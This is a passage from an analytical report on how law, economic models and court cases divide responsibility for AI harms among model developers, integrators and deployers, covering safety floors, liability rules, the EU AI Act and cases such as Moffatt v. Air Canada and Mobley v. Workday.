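| Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer only | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Deployer only | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Both | 40 | 20 | 60 |

The best outcome is for both companies to take precautions, but making one of them pay for all the harm does not achieve it. If the deployer bears all the harm, the developer has no reason to spend anything, and the total is 75. If the developer bears it all, the deployer does nothing, and the total is 80. Splitting the harm equally also fails, because when the deployer is already careful, the developer's precaution reduces the harm by 40 but saves the developer only 20, less than the 25 it costs.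 A law that makes both companies liable has the same weakness if they ultimately share the damages in fixed proportions.

A negligence rule can solve the problem. Suppose the developer pays for all the harm if it skips its precaution, and the deployer pays for all of it otherwise. The developer then takes the precaution, because it costs 25 and skipping it would mean paying at least 60. The deployer expects this and takes its own precaution too, since spending 15 reduces its liability from 55 to 20.

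The economist Steven Shavell put this reasoning into mathematical form. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) credits his 1980 work with the foundational results on negligence and on strict liability, under which a party pays for harm no matter how careful it was. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, take from his later work the rule that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the least cost, but that if several parties can reduce it, each needs to bear some liability. One advantage of strict liability over negligence is that it gives a developer a reason to limit how many risky uses it sells to. Under negligence, the developer has no such reason as long as it meets the required standard in each use.

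Negligence also requires a court to know who was careful, which is hard to establish for AI. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) points out that a user who gets a poor result cannot tell whether the cause was bad luck or the provider deliberately lowering quality. Leaving after a failure may not discipline the provider either. If payment depends on results and the customer quits at the first bad one, the provider expects to receive nothing at that point, so it has no incentive to pay for a better model.

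Liability has little effect on a company that cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who loses $100,000. The victim and a wealthy defendant are each 1 percent at fault, and a much poorer defendant is 98 percent at fault. Under proportionate liability, the wealthy defendant owes $1,000, and the victim may never collect the $98,000 that the poorer one owes. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the wealthy defendant alone. This rule protects victims and gives a large developer a reason to care which small integrators it supplies. But it can also make a company pay for harm it could hardly have prevented, and it does not deter a defendant who cannot pay.

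Jurors may also blame someone other than the party the law is trying to influence. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases involving generative AI, and 36 percent put some of the fault on the AI system itself. After being told that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, participants shifted some of that blame to the victim or the person using the system in 27 to 73 percent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on the measure. The experiment treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so it does not show how jurors would divide fault between them.

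### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Governments can also set minimum safety standards instead of waiting for accidents. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied which company such a standard should apply to. In their model, a developer brings a product to some level of safety. A domain specialist, equivalent to an integrator, then adapts the product for a particular use. The integrator sees the developer's safety level and can raise it. The two companies share the revenue.

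In the simplest version, safety is the only feature of the product. Revenue equals the final safety level, S. If d is the part that the developer supplied and δ is its share of the revenue, the payoffs are:

developer's payoff = δ × S − d²

integrator's payoff = (1 − δ) × S − (S − d)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as a company does more of it. With equal shares, each company earns 0.5 from one more unit of safety. The next unit costs twice the amount the company has already supplied, so each company stops at 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875 after costs.

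Now suppose a regulator requires the integrator to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the market already provides. The developer can stop investing, because the integrator will still have to reach 0.49. The integrator agrees because it would still make a tiny profit of 0.245 − 0.2401 = 0.0049. The developer now earns 0.245, safety has fallen to 0.49, and the integrator has lost almost all its profit.

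The table compares four rules, with revenue still split equally. The row for a floor of 1 on the integrator alone uses the same formulas, but the paper does not work through that case.

| Rule | Developer supplies | Integrator adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Integrator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the integrator | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
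| Floor of 1 on the integrator | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A weaker floor can reduce safety by more than 0.01. With equal shares, the developer gains from investing nothing whenever the floor is between 0.375 and 0.50. A floor of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the product would earn so little that the developer prefers to keep investing.

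Strong floors do not backfire in this model, even if they apply only to the integrator. A floor of 1 on the integrator alone doubles safety, just as floors on both companies do. The developer does some of the safety work because the integrator would otherwise lose money and withdraw, but it does only enough to keep the integrator in business, and it takes all the profit. Floors on both companies divide the work evenly, which costs less in total because each company's costs rise steeply as it does more.

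Both companies earn more with the two floors than with no regulation, but they can't simply agree on higher safety without a regulator, because the integrator would break the agreement. Once the developer had supplied 0.50, the integrator would add only 0.25, which would raise its payoff from 0.25 to 0.3125. The developer's payoff would drop to 0.125, so it would not supply 0.50 to begin with. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation in this case as a commitment device and suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

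The equal split is a simplification. In the paper's proof, the two companies bargain over their shares after they learn the floor and choose the split that gives them the highest combined payoff. Without a floor, they still split the revenue equally. With a floor of 0.49, the developer receives 87.75 percent of the revenue. It supplies 0.245 of the safety, almost what it supplied without the floor, and earns about 0.37, while the integrator earns nothing. Final safety is still 0.49, so the rule still backfires even though the developer keeps working on safety.

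Bargaining also narrows the range of floors that reduce safety, to roughly 0.44 to 0.50 by the same formulas. With a floor of 0.40, for instance, the companies do better by giving the developer slightly less than 40 percent of the revenue. A developer with a smaller share invests less, so it would save less by stopping. It therefore keeps investing, and final safety stays at 0.50.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the integrator will backfire. The proof covers the version with safety alone and squared costs. They also solved 49,686 numerical cases of a version in which the companies invest in both performance and safety, and again found backfiring when the floor was just below the unregulated level. Weak rules that apply only to downstream companies, such as a testing requirement that most integrators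 would already meet, may therefore backfire. The best results came from floors on both companies, so the findings don't support leaving integrators unregulated.

### One developer and many competing buyers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) replaces the single integrator with several businesses that buy access to the same model and compete for customers. One of the paper's examples is a group of travel agencies whose AI chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The developer invests in safety first and then negotiates a fee with each buyer separately. After that, each buyer decides how much safety work to add, for instance by training the model further on its own data, and then the buyers compete.

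In this model, accidents cost the buyers money through lost reputation or penalties, and the developer pays nothing directly. It still has a reason to invest, because buyers will pay more for a safer model. Each buyer adds:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here n is the developer's investment, measured in units of safety data, where n = 1 is the model's original safety. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 and reflects that the developer's general data is less useful to a buyer than data about the buyer's own work. The target k_m is the level at which one more unit of safety data would cost a buyer as much as it saves. It rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the cost of data. A buyer subtracts what the developer has already provided from this target and supplies the rest.

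Suppose k_m is 10 and ρ is 0.5, so the developer's investment is worth its square root to each buyer. There are 16 buyers, and each unit of data costs 1.

| Developer's investment, n | Worth to each buyer, √n | Each buyer adds, k* | Safety of each product | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 + 96 = 111 |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 63 + 32 = 95 |
| 144 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 143 + 0 = 143 |

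If the developer increases its investment from 16 to 64, its buyers can spend 64 less and every product stays as safe as before. The developer spends 48 more, so the industry saves 16. But under a subscription fee, a developer with the same bargaining power as its buyers collects only half of their savings. It would receive 32 for spending an extra 48, so it keeps its investment at 16.

This is a hold-up problem in which the seller is the victim, because the developer has already spent money on safety when it negotiates the fee. The buyers would gain as a group by paying for more safety work in advance, but each negotiates alone. In the illustration, the developer's underinvestment wastes money without reducing safety, because the buyers make up the difference. If the developer already provides more safety than the buyers would have aimed for, the buyers add none, so any underinvestment by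 the developer makes the products less safe.

Tsoy finds that the buyers tend to make the opposite mistake and spend more than would maximize the industry's profit. A buyer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. The buyer gains those sales, but its rivals' losses mostly cancel out the gain for the industry. The effect can be large with 16 buyers selling fairly similar products. If the products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and accident costs fall in inverse proportion to safety data, the buyers aim for a target of 10, when 4.1 would maximize their joint profit.

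Companies can "overinvest" in this sense without making products safer than the public would want. Tsoy also calculates a target for what he calls market welfare, which adds customers' benefit from the products to the industry's profit. In the same illustration this target is 9.4, so nearly all the apparent excess disappears.

### Why the two models disagree about weak floors

In Tsoy's model, a floor below the buyers' own target has no effect, such as a floor of 9 in the illustration, where every product already has a safety of 10. If the developer stopped investing, each buyer would raise its contribution from 6 to 9 and reach 10 again. Buyers would do this with or without the floor, so the floor gives the developer no new way to save money.

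In the 2025 model, by contrast, an unregulated integrator adds 0.25 to whatever the developer supplies. If the developer supplied nothing, safety would fall to 0.25 and the developer's payoff would fall from 0.1875 to 0.125. The developer keeps investing to avoid this loss. A safety floor of 0.49 removes the loss by forcing the integrator to make up any shortfall.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's squared costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining, but the costs alone are enough to explain it. When each extra unit of safety costs the buyer the same amount but adds less benefit than the last, the buyer aims for a fixed total and makes up for whatever the developer leaves out. If the benefit per unit is constant and the cost of the buyer's own work rises, the buyer contributes a fixed amount regardless of how much the developer does.

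Which description is closer to reality probably depends on the safety task. A buyer can often test twice as many claims for about twice the price, which fits Tsoy's assumption. Correcting a model's behavior from outside with instructions and filters is more likely to get harder with each further improvement, which fits the assumption of rising costs. Weak rules for integrators would then be riskiest where integrators have to compensate for faults in the model. If repairing a fault requires changing weights that the integrator cannot access, the developer cannot leave the work to the integrator, and neither description fits well.

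A floor above the buyers' target raises safety in Tsoy's model, but the developer may not contribute to the increase. With a floor of 15 in the illustration, the developer keeps its investment at 16 and each buyer has to add 11 instead of 6. If the floor is too strict, buyers may give up the AI system. A floor on the developer's own investment does not reduce the safety of the final products, although a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies in the model raise safety without lowering profits, but the government has to pay for them.

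### Liability for the user alone

Neither of these models is much help in understanding a rule that makes only the user liable. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) examines such a rule for doctors who use diagnostic AI. In the paper's model, a company chooses how accurate its tool will be for each of two groups of patients, and accuracy costs more to achieve for the disadvantaged group. If the tool is less accurate for that group, a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in it may be liable, but the company is not.

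The doctor in the model uses the tool only when unsure enough about the right treatment that its advice is worth the cost. In an invented example based on the model's formulas, the tool is 80 percent accurate for disadvantaged patients, and the cost of using it, after any payment to the doctor, is 5 percent of the benefit of a correct treatment. Without liability, the doctor uses the tool for half of these patients. A liability cost equal to half the benefit of a correct treatment reduces that to 30 percent. The liability rule therefore makes the doctor avoid the tool for more of the patients it was meant to protect, without making the tool more accurate.

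The company earns a fee for each use, so it loses money when doctors stop using the tool. As liability rises further, the company has more reason to improve accuracy for disadvantaged patients. If it raised their accuracy from 80 to 90 percent in the invented case, the doctor would use the tool for 60 percent of these patients, more than before the rule. In Luan and colleagues' model, use therefore first falls and then rises as liability increases. They also find that requiring equal accuracy for both groups can harm both, because the company may lower accuracy a lot for one group and raise it only slightly for the other.

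This supports part of the argument for holding deployers responsible. A deployer that has to pay for a tool's errors will buy fewer inaccurate tools, and its supplier may improve the tool in response. But the doctor in the model knows how accurate the tool is for each group, from validation results or experience. A deployer that doesn't know this can't reward a supplier for improving. It can only reduce its overall use of AI, which would hurt careful and careless suppliers alike.

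### What the models leave out

The AI supply-chain models also assume that companies can observe safety. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the integrator sees what the developer has supplied, revenue rises with safety, and the regulator can enforce an exact safety floor. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement. If a regulator can measure only part of safety, a floor, like a bonus for measured work, can draw effort away from the parts that are not measured. The models also leave out aspects of quality that cannot be written into an enforceable contract.

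That omission matters most for one of Tsoy's more surprising results. In an appendix, he lets the developer bear some of the accident costs and finds that moving existing liability from buyers to the developer changes neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the developer charges a higher fee. This would make much of the argument between supporters of developer and deployer liability pointless if it held in practice, but it assumes that the developer and each buyer negotiate the buyer's safety work together with the fee. A developer that cannot check how carefully its buyers test their products cannot enforce such a deal, and who is liable then affects who takes care, as in the accident example.

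Tsoy distinguishes moving existing liability from adding new liability. New liability for the developer usually increases safety if more safety work would prevent the accidents. If most of the accidents would happen anyway, the added cost mainly reduces profits, and the companies may spend less on safety. The effect of liability also depends on insurance. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds that a provider spends too little on safety if insurance covers all losses and the provider bears none of them.

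Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, and counting it can reverse his conclusion about buyers. In the illustration with 16 buyers, the buyers aimed for 10, slightly more than the best target for market welfare, 9.4. Suppose that each accident also costs consumers as much as it costs the buyer, that nobody compensates them, and that more safety data reduces their losses in the same way as the buyer's. The formula in his appendix then gives a best target of 12.9, which means the buyers are investing too little.

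The appendix also shows that counting consumer harm can lower the best target. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so companies sell more of them, and some accidents will happen however much they invest. If most of the harm is unavoidable, the extra sales can do more damage than the extra safety prevents. The higher target seems more relevant to the insurer's claims assistant, because testing could catch many of the wrongful refusals.

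The model by Laufer and colleagues does not include victims, so its result that two floors benefit everyone applies only to the two companies. Higher safety presumably helps the public too, but the model cannot be used to work out how much safety would be enough.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and limits his analysis to less serious errors that become steadily rarer as companies add safety data. Companies can learn from many small errors and can usually afford to pay for them, but they may be unable to do either with a disaster. Suppose a $5 million precaution removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100 billion in damage, which makes it worth $100 million to society. A company with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so it would not spend $5 million to save an expected $1 million. Assigning all the liability to this company would not change its decision, even if it were the cheapest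 cost avoider. A regulator would have to require the precaution in advance or make the company carry enough insurance to pay for the damage.

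## What statutes and courts assign to developers and deployers

Actual law has more gaps than the rules economists model, and much of it has been delayed. The European Union has postponed until December 2027 most of the AI Act provisions that matter to buyers. Colorado repealed the first broad American law of this kind before it took effect. Meanwhile, courts have been using older laws on discrimination and false statements to decide who is responsible for an AI system.

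### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The AI Act of 2024 assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. In the insurer's case, the software firm is the provider of the claims assistant because it sells the assistant under its own name. The model company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks, and the Act has separate rules for such models.

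Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or scoring creditworthiness, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

| Role | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, tell integrators what it can and cannot do, publish a summary of the training data; for the most powerful models, also test for and reduce large-scale risks | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
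| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test accuracy, write instructions for use, build in logging and human oversight, check compliance before sale, monitor afterwards | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the input data it controls, monitor, keep logs, warn the provider of risks | Same dates as for the provider |

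This division roughly follows who has the means to do each task. The provider has to test the system for its intended purpose. The deployer has to monitor it in use, and some deployers, including public bodies and banks that score credit, must also assess in advance how it could affect people's rights. But no clause requires ordinary deployers to test the system on their own records before relying on it.

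The model company also has no duty to give the insurer documentation. It owes that to companies that build its model into their systems, such as the software firm. Developers of open models are exempt from this duty unless the model is among the most powerful. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine model providers that break the rules.

The high-risk rules would probably not cover the claims assistant. The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of home-insurance claims. The insurer and the software firm would then have only light duties under the Act, such as helping their staff understand AI, even though the assistant can lead to 400 wrongful refusals a year.

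### When a buyer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a buyer takes on all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. When a buyer only adds its name, the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently. Changing the purpose is the easiest to do by accident. If an employer buys a general chatbot and instructs it to rank job applicants, the law will treat the employer as the provider of a high-risk hiring system.

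The chatbot's seller then stops being the provider of that system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, still requires the seller to give the employer technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. These duties don't apply if the seller has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the product's terms could therefore leave the employer with every provider duty and no right to the documents it needs to fulfill them. The exception is fair to a seller that never wanted its chatbot to judge applicants, and it may deter careful employers from using it that way, but it does the most harm to employers that don't read the terms.

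Under a separate rule, companies that supply a model or another component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. The amendments made violations of both information rules punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

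A buyer that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can also become a model provider. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than an ordinary buyer would use. Fine-tuning a high-risk system is riskier for the buyer, because the change may count as a substantial modification if the original provider did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance. An employer that retrains a hiring tool to remove a bias could take on the full set of provider duties, while one that reports the bias and stops using the tool would not. This discourages buyers from fixing faults they notice, but it also deters untrained buyers from changing a system that someone else has tested.

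### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Before the amendments, the rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for regulated products from August 2, 2027. The European Union postponed these dates because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their authorities. Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so a buyer that rebrands or repurposes a system does not yet take on a high-risk provider's duties.

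Many systems will be exempt from the high-risk requirements even after the December 2027 deadline. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before then, it can keep selling the same type without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. The exemption gives vendors a reason to release products early, and it may also discourage large improvements, including safety improvements. The regulation does not specify whether replacing a product's underlying model counts as a significant change. For a product like the claims assistant, that is the change most likely to matter.

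Other parts of the Act are in force. National market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that each country must set up its authority before it can enforce the Act in practice. Since February 2025, providers and deployers have also had a duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Under the amendments, they must support training but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

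A ban that took effect on December 2, 2026, divides responsibility more precisely than most of the Act. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider violates the ban if it intends its system to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A deployer violates the ban only if it uses the system to produce such material. A company that buys an image generator with poor safeguards and uses it for advertisements therefore does not violate the ban, but the provider, which could have added safeguards, does.

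Who supervises an AI system also depends on whether its provider made the general-purpose model inside it. If the same company or corporate group made both, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system, with exceptions for some sensitive uses. If the model comes from another company, a national authority generally supervises the system and the AI Office supervises the model. Deployers outside the provider's group stay under national supervision. If the claims assistant's fault lay partly in the model and partly in the software firm's instructions, no single authority would oversee both.

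### Product liability for software and its components

The AI Act mostly sets duties for companies and fines for breaching them. Compensation for victims comes from other laws. One of the main ones is the Product Liability Directive, which the EU revised in 2024. The revised version covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

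The directive imposes strict liability, so a victim has to prove only that a product was defective and caused the damage. It expressly counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that a court assessing a defect must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. The maker also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls. Software given away outside commercial activity is exempt.

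Component makers are liable too, if their component made the product defective and the product's maker integrated it or agreed to its integration. Suppose hospital software built on another company's model recommends a dangerous dose because of a fault in the model. An injured patient could sue the software firm, the model company or both, and each would be liable for the full amount. The hospital would not be liable under the directive, though it could be under ordinary malpractice law. But if the hospital substantially modified the software outside the software firm's control and then put it into service, the directive would treat it as a manufacturer.

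Unlike the AI Act's information duties, the directive therefore applies to a developer that has no contract with either the victim or the deployer. However, individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. They can't claim for discrimination or purely financial loss. A household whose insurer wrongly refused its claim would have to rely on its insurance contract instead, and a job applicant who was discriminated against would have to rely on discrimination law.

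### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that divides AI duties between developers and deployers. Colorado came closest at state level with a 2024 act that would have required both to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which dropped that duty for both, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The replacement followed a federal lawsuit against the original law, which the state's attorney general had agreed not to enforce in the meantime, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

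Colorado's new AI law applies to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's attorney general has until the same day to write rules clarifying what companies must disclose. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) lists the main duties of developers and deployers as documenting what a tool is for, notifying consumers before a decision, and explaining unfavorable outcomes within 30 days. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and liability depends on a tool's intended use. The law also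 voids contract terms that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory acts, and Holland & Knight (2026) expects that companies will need to review their vendor contracts immediately.

Colorado has replaced its 2024 duty of care with a disclosure rule. The earlier duty resembled a negligence rule applied to both the developer and the deployer, which in theory can lead both to take precautions. A disclosure rule works only if somebody acts on what the companies disclose. A rejected consumer may learn that a tool played a part in the decision and what it was for, but will rarely be able to tell whether the developer or the deployer caused a mistake.

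Other laws stop companies from blaming the software. Since January 1, 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that another company was at fault, which leaves the court to divide the blame. California is also suing OpenAI over its safeguards. Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, focuses on deployers. It prevents employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

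New York City also puts the duty on the user. Employers there may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. This is one of the few laws that require testing before use, and fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But an employer may be able to rely on an audit that pooled data from several employers, which can miss a problem specific to its own applicants.

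Texas's AI law, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers both developers and deployers but requires proof of intent to discriminate. Few faults in purchased systems are intentional, so a vendor that tests too little or an employer that never checks its results would usually not be liable under the law.

### What bank supervisors expect of a purchased model

Bank supervisors dealt with purchased models long before anyone passed an AI law. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, telling banks to apply the same principles to a vendor's model as to their own. The regulators recognized that a vendor might keep its code and methods secret. They asked banks to obtain the vendor's test results, compare the model's output with the bank's own outcomes, and plan for the vendor ending support. In 2023, American bank regulators issued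 joint guidance on suppliers in general, stating that hiring a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility for doing the work safely and legally.

This approach calls for the local evaluation that the EU AI Act omits. Even when a model is secret and a bank can't inspect it, the bank can still compare the model's predictions with what happened. This works well for credit scores, because borrowers eventually repay or default, but less well for an assistant that writes text or recommends refusing claims, because later events may not show what the correct answer was.

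The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. Firms remain fully responsible when they buy technology services. If a service supports an important function, the contract must give the firm and its supervisors rights to inspect and audit the supplier. An EU insurer that bought the claims assistant would therefore probably get more access from financial law than from the AI Act. European supervisors can also oversee the most critical technology suppliers directly.

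British regulation places more responsibility on individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named managers are accountable for parts of a firm's business. Reed and colleagues argue that this assumes managers can foresee and control risks, which is harder when an AI system chooses its own way of reaching a goal. The Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review (2026), which they cite, acknowledges that the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible for a decision made using AI.

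### Three disputes about who answers for an AI system

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held a deployer liable for false information from its chatbot. The chatbot, on the airline's website, told Jake Moffatt he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

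The decision does not bind other courts, and no supplier was a party to the case. It settles whom a customer can sue, but not whether a deployer can recover the money from whoever built the chatbot. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the result is right because an AI agent acts for the organization that deploys it, just as an employee does. If companies could disown a chatbot's mistakes, they would have a reason to replace staff with software even where the software was worse. This argument is convincing for promises to customers, but weaker as an account of who could have prevented the error, which the tribunal did not need to investigate.

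In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley and other job applicants are suing Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against them when they applied to companies that use its software. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin went further for claims under California's employment law. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on that of its customers (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Under her ruling, a vendor is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities it carries out for an employer.

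These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed applicants to join a collective age-discrimination claim. The legal standard at that stage is lenient (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The hearing on breaking up the group is scheduled for March 9, 2027, according to Mills.

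According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that differences among its features and customers make a collective claim impossible. It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. More than 11,500 organizations use its software. If the court agrees with Workday, vendors could still be directly liable in principle, but each applicant would have to sue alone over one lost job opportunity, and few would. The variety among customers that makes a vendor's testing difficult would then also protect the vendor from most claims.

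The third dispute involves a company that is both developer and deployer. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The ruling became public in June. The system had confused two Munich publishers with disreputable companies and linked them to subscription scams. The court issued an interim injunction backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google is set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

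German courts had previously shielded search engines from direct liability for the pages they listed. A Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews differently because the summaries use their own wording, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and applying the old rule would leave victims without a remedy, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The court also rejected Google's argument that users can check the sources themselves, The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reported.

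Because Google built the model and runs the search engine, the court did not have to decide whether the developer or the deployer was responsible. Its reasons concern publishing more than training, so they would probably apply to a newspaper that bought a summarizing tool and put the results on its own site. They would be much less relevant to the company that sold the tool. The ruling is also preliminary and from a lower court, so it is a weak basis for predicting how German law will treat supply chains with more companies.

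### A legal duty without the evidence to meet it

An insurer can be liable for a wrongful refusal and still be unable to find out why it happened. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that EU law is getting better at identifying who has a duty, but the organization that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence. Business software often records an AI service's inputs and outputs, but it may not record the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result. If the supplier has since replaced the model, nobody can reproduce the decision.

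In the insurer's case, a household might challenge a refusal made in the week after the overnight update. The insurer could meet its legal duty to that household by having another adjuster reread the file and then paying the claim. But it could not show that the update caused the error, so it would have no reason to look for the other households affected.

Lawyers disagree about how far a deployer's ignorance of a system's workings should excuse it. Reed and colleagues cite research arguing that it is fair to hold people accountable only if they knew of a risk and could control it, and that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. Blycha and colleagues answer that, under the law, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Published incidents have made it well known that AI agents can exceed their instructions, so a company that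 deploys one has to limit its authority and be able to shut it off. Their argument is stronger where the deployer can set such limits. For example, an insurer that knows it can't see inside an assistant can still limit it to summarizing files. But making the insurer pay for a fault in the model won't get the fault fixed unless the insurer can show its supplier what went wrong.

One response is to put the duty on whoever has the evidence. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders, makes an automated decision under data protection law when it produces a score that a lender draws strongly on. One of the court's reasons was that the lender generally doesn't have the information about the score that a rejected applicant is entitled to request. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose recommendations adjusters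 almost always follow. It would help less if the fault lay in how the customer used the output, because the vendor can't see that.

The AI Act instead moves information to the party with the duty, through the documentation and access rules in Article 25. Those rules will not apply before December 2, 2027. They also favor companies that count as providers, and they do little about risks that arise when several companies' components interact.

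Courts can also make it easier for victims to prove their case. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules give developers a reason to keep good records. The Commission proposed similar help for victims in fault-based lawsuits over AI, which could have covered more kinds of harm, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

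Reed and colleagues think the regulations that now apply to buyers of AI systems should also cover developers and other suppliers. They think reviewing an autonomous system's actions after the fact does little to manage risk, so regulators need to act earlier. Direct supervision would spare thousands of buyers from each demanding the same documents from the same few developers, but regulators could not use it to identify which of a particular insurer's refusals were wrong.

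Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would tie each AI agent to a legally responsible person or organization. Software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms in real time and keep a record. They acknowledge that the system is limited by participants outside it and that nobody has yet validated it empirically. A simpler remedy would address much of the insurer's problem. If the software firm labeled each recommendation with the versions of the model and instructions that produced it, the insurer could at least identify every claim decided after the update and reopen the refusals.

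## What contracts, vendor disclosures and insurance assign

A contract could require the software firm to label its recommendations in this way. Companies can use contracts to assign work and costs that the law leaves unassigned, within limits such as Colorado's rule against indemnities for discrimination. But the developer usually writes the first contract in the chain, and smaller customers accept it unchanged.

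### What two leading developers promise

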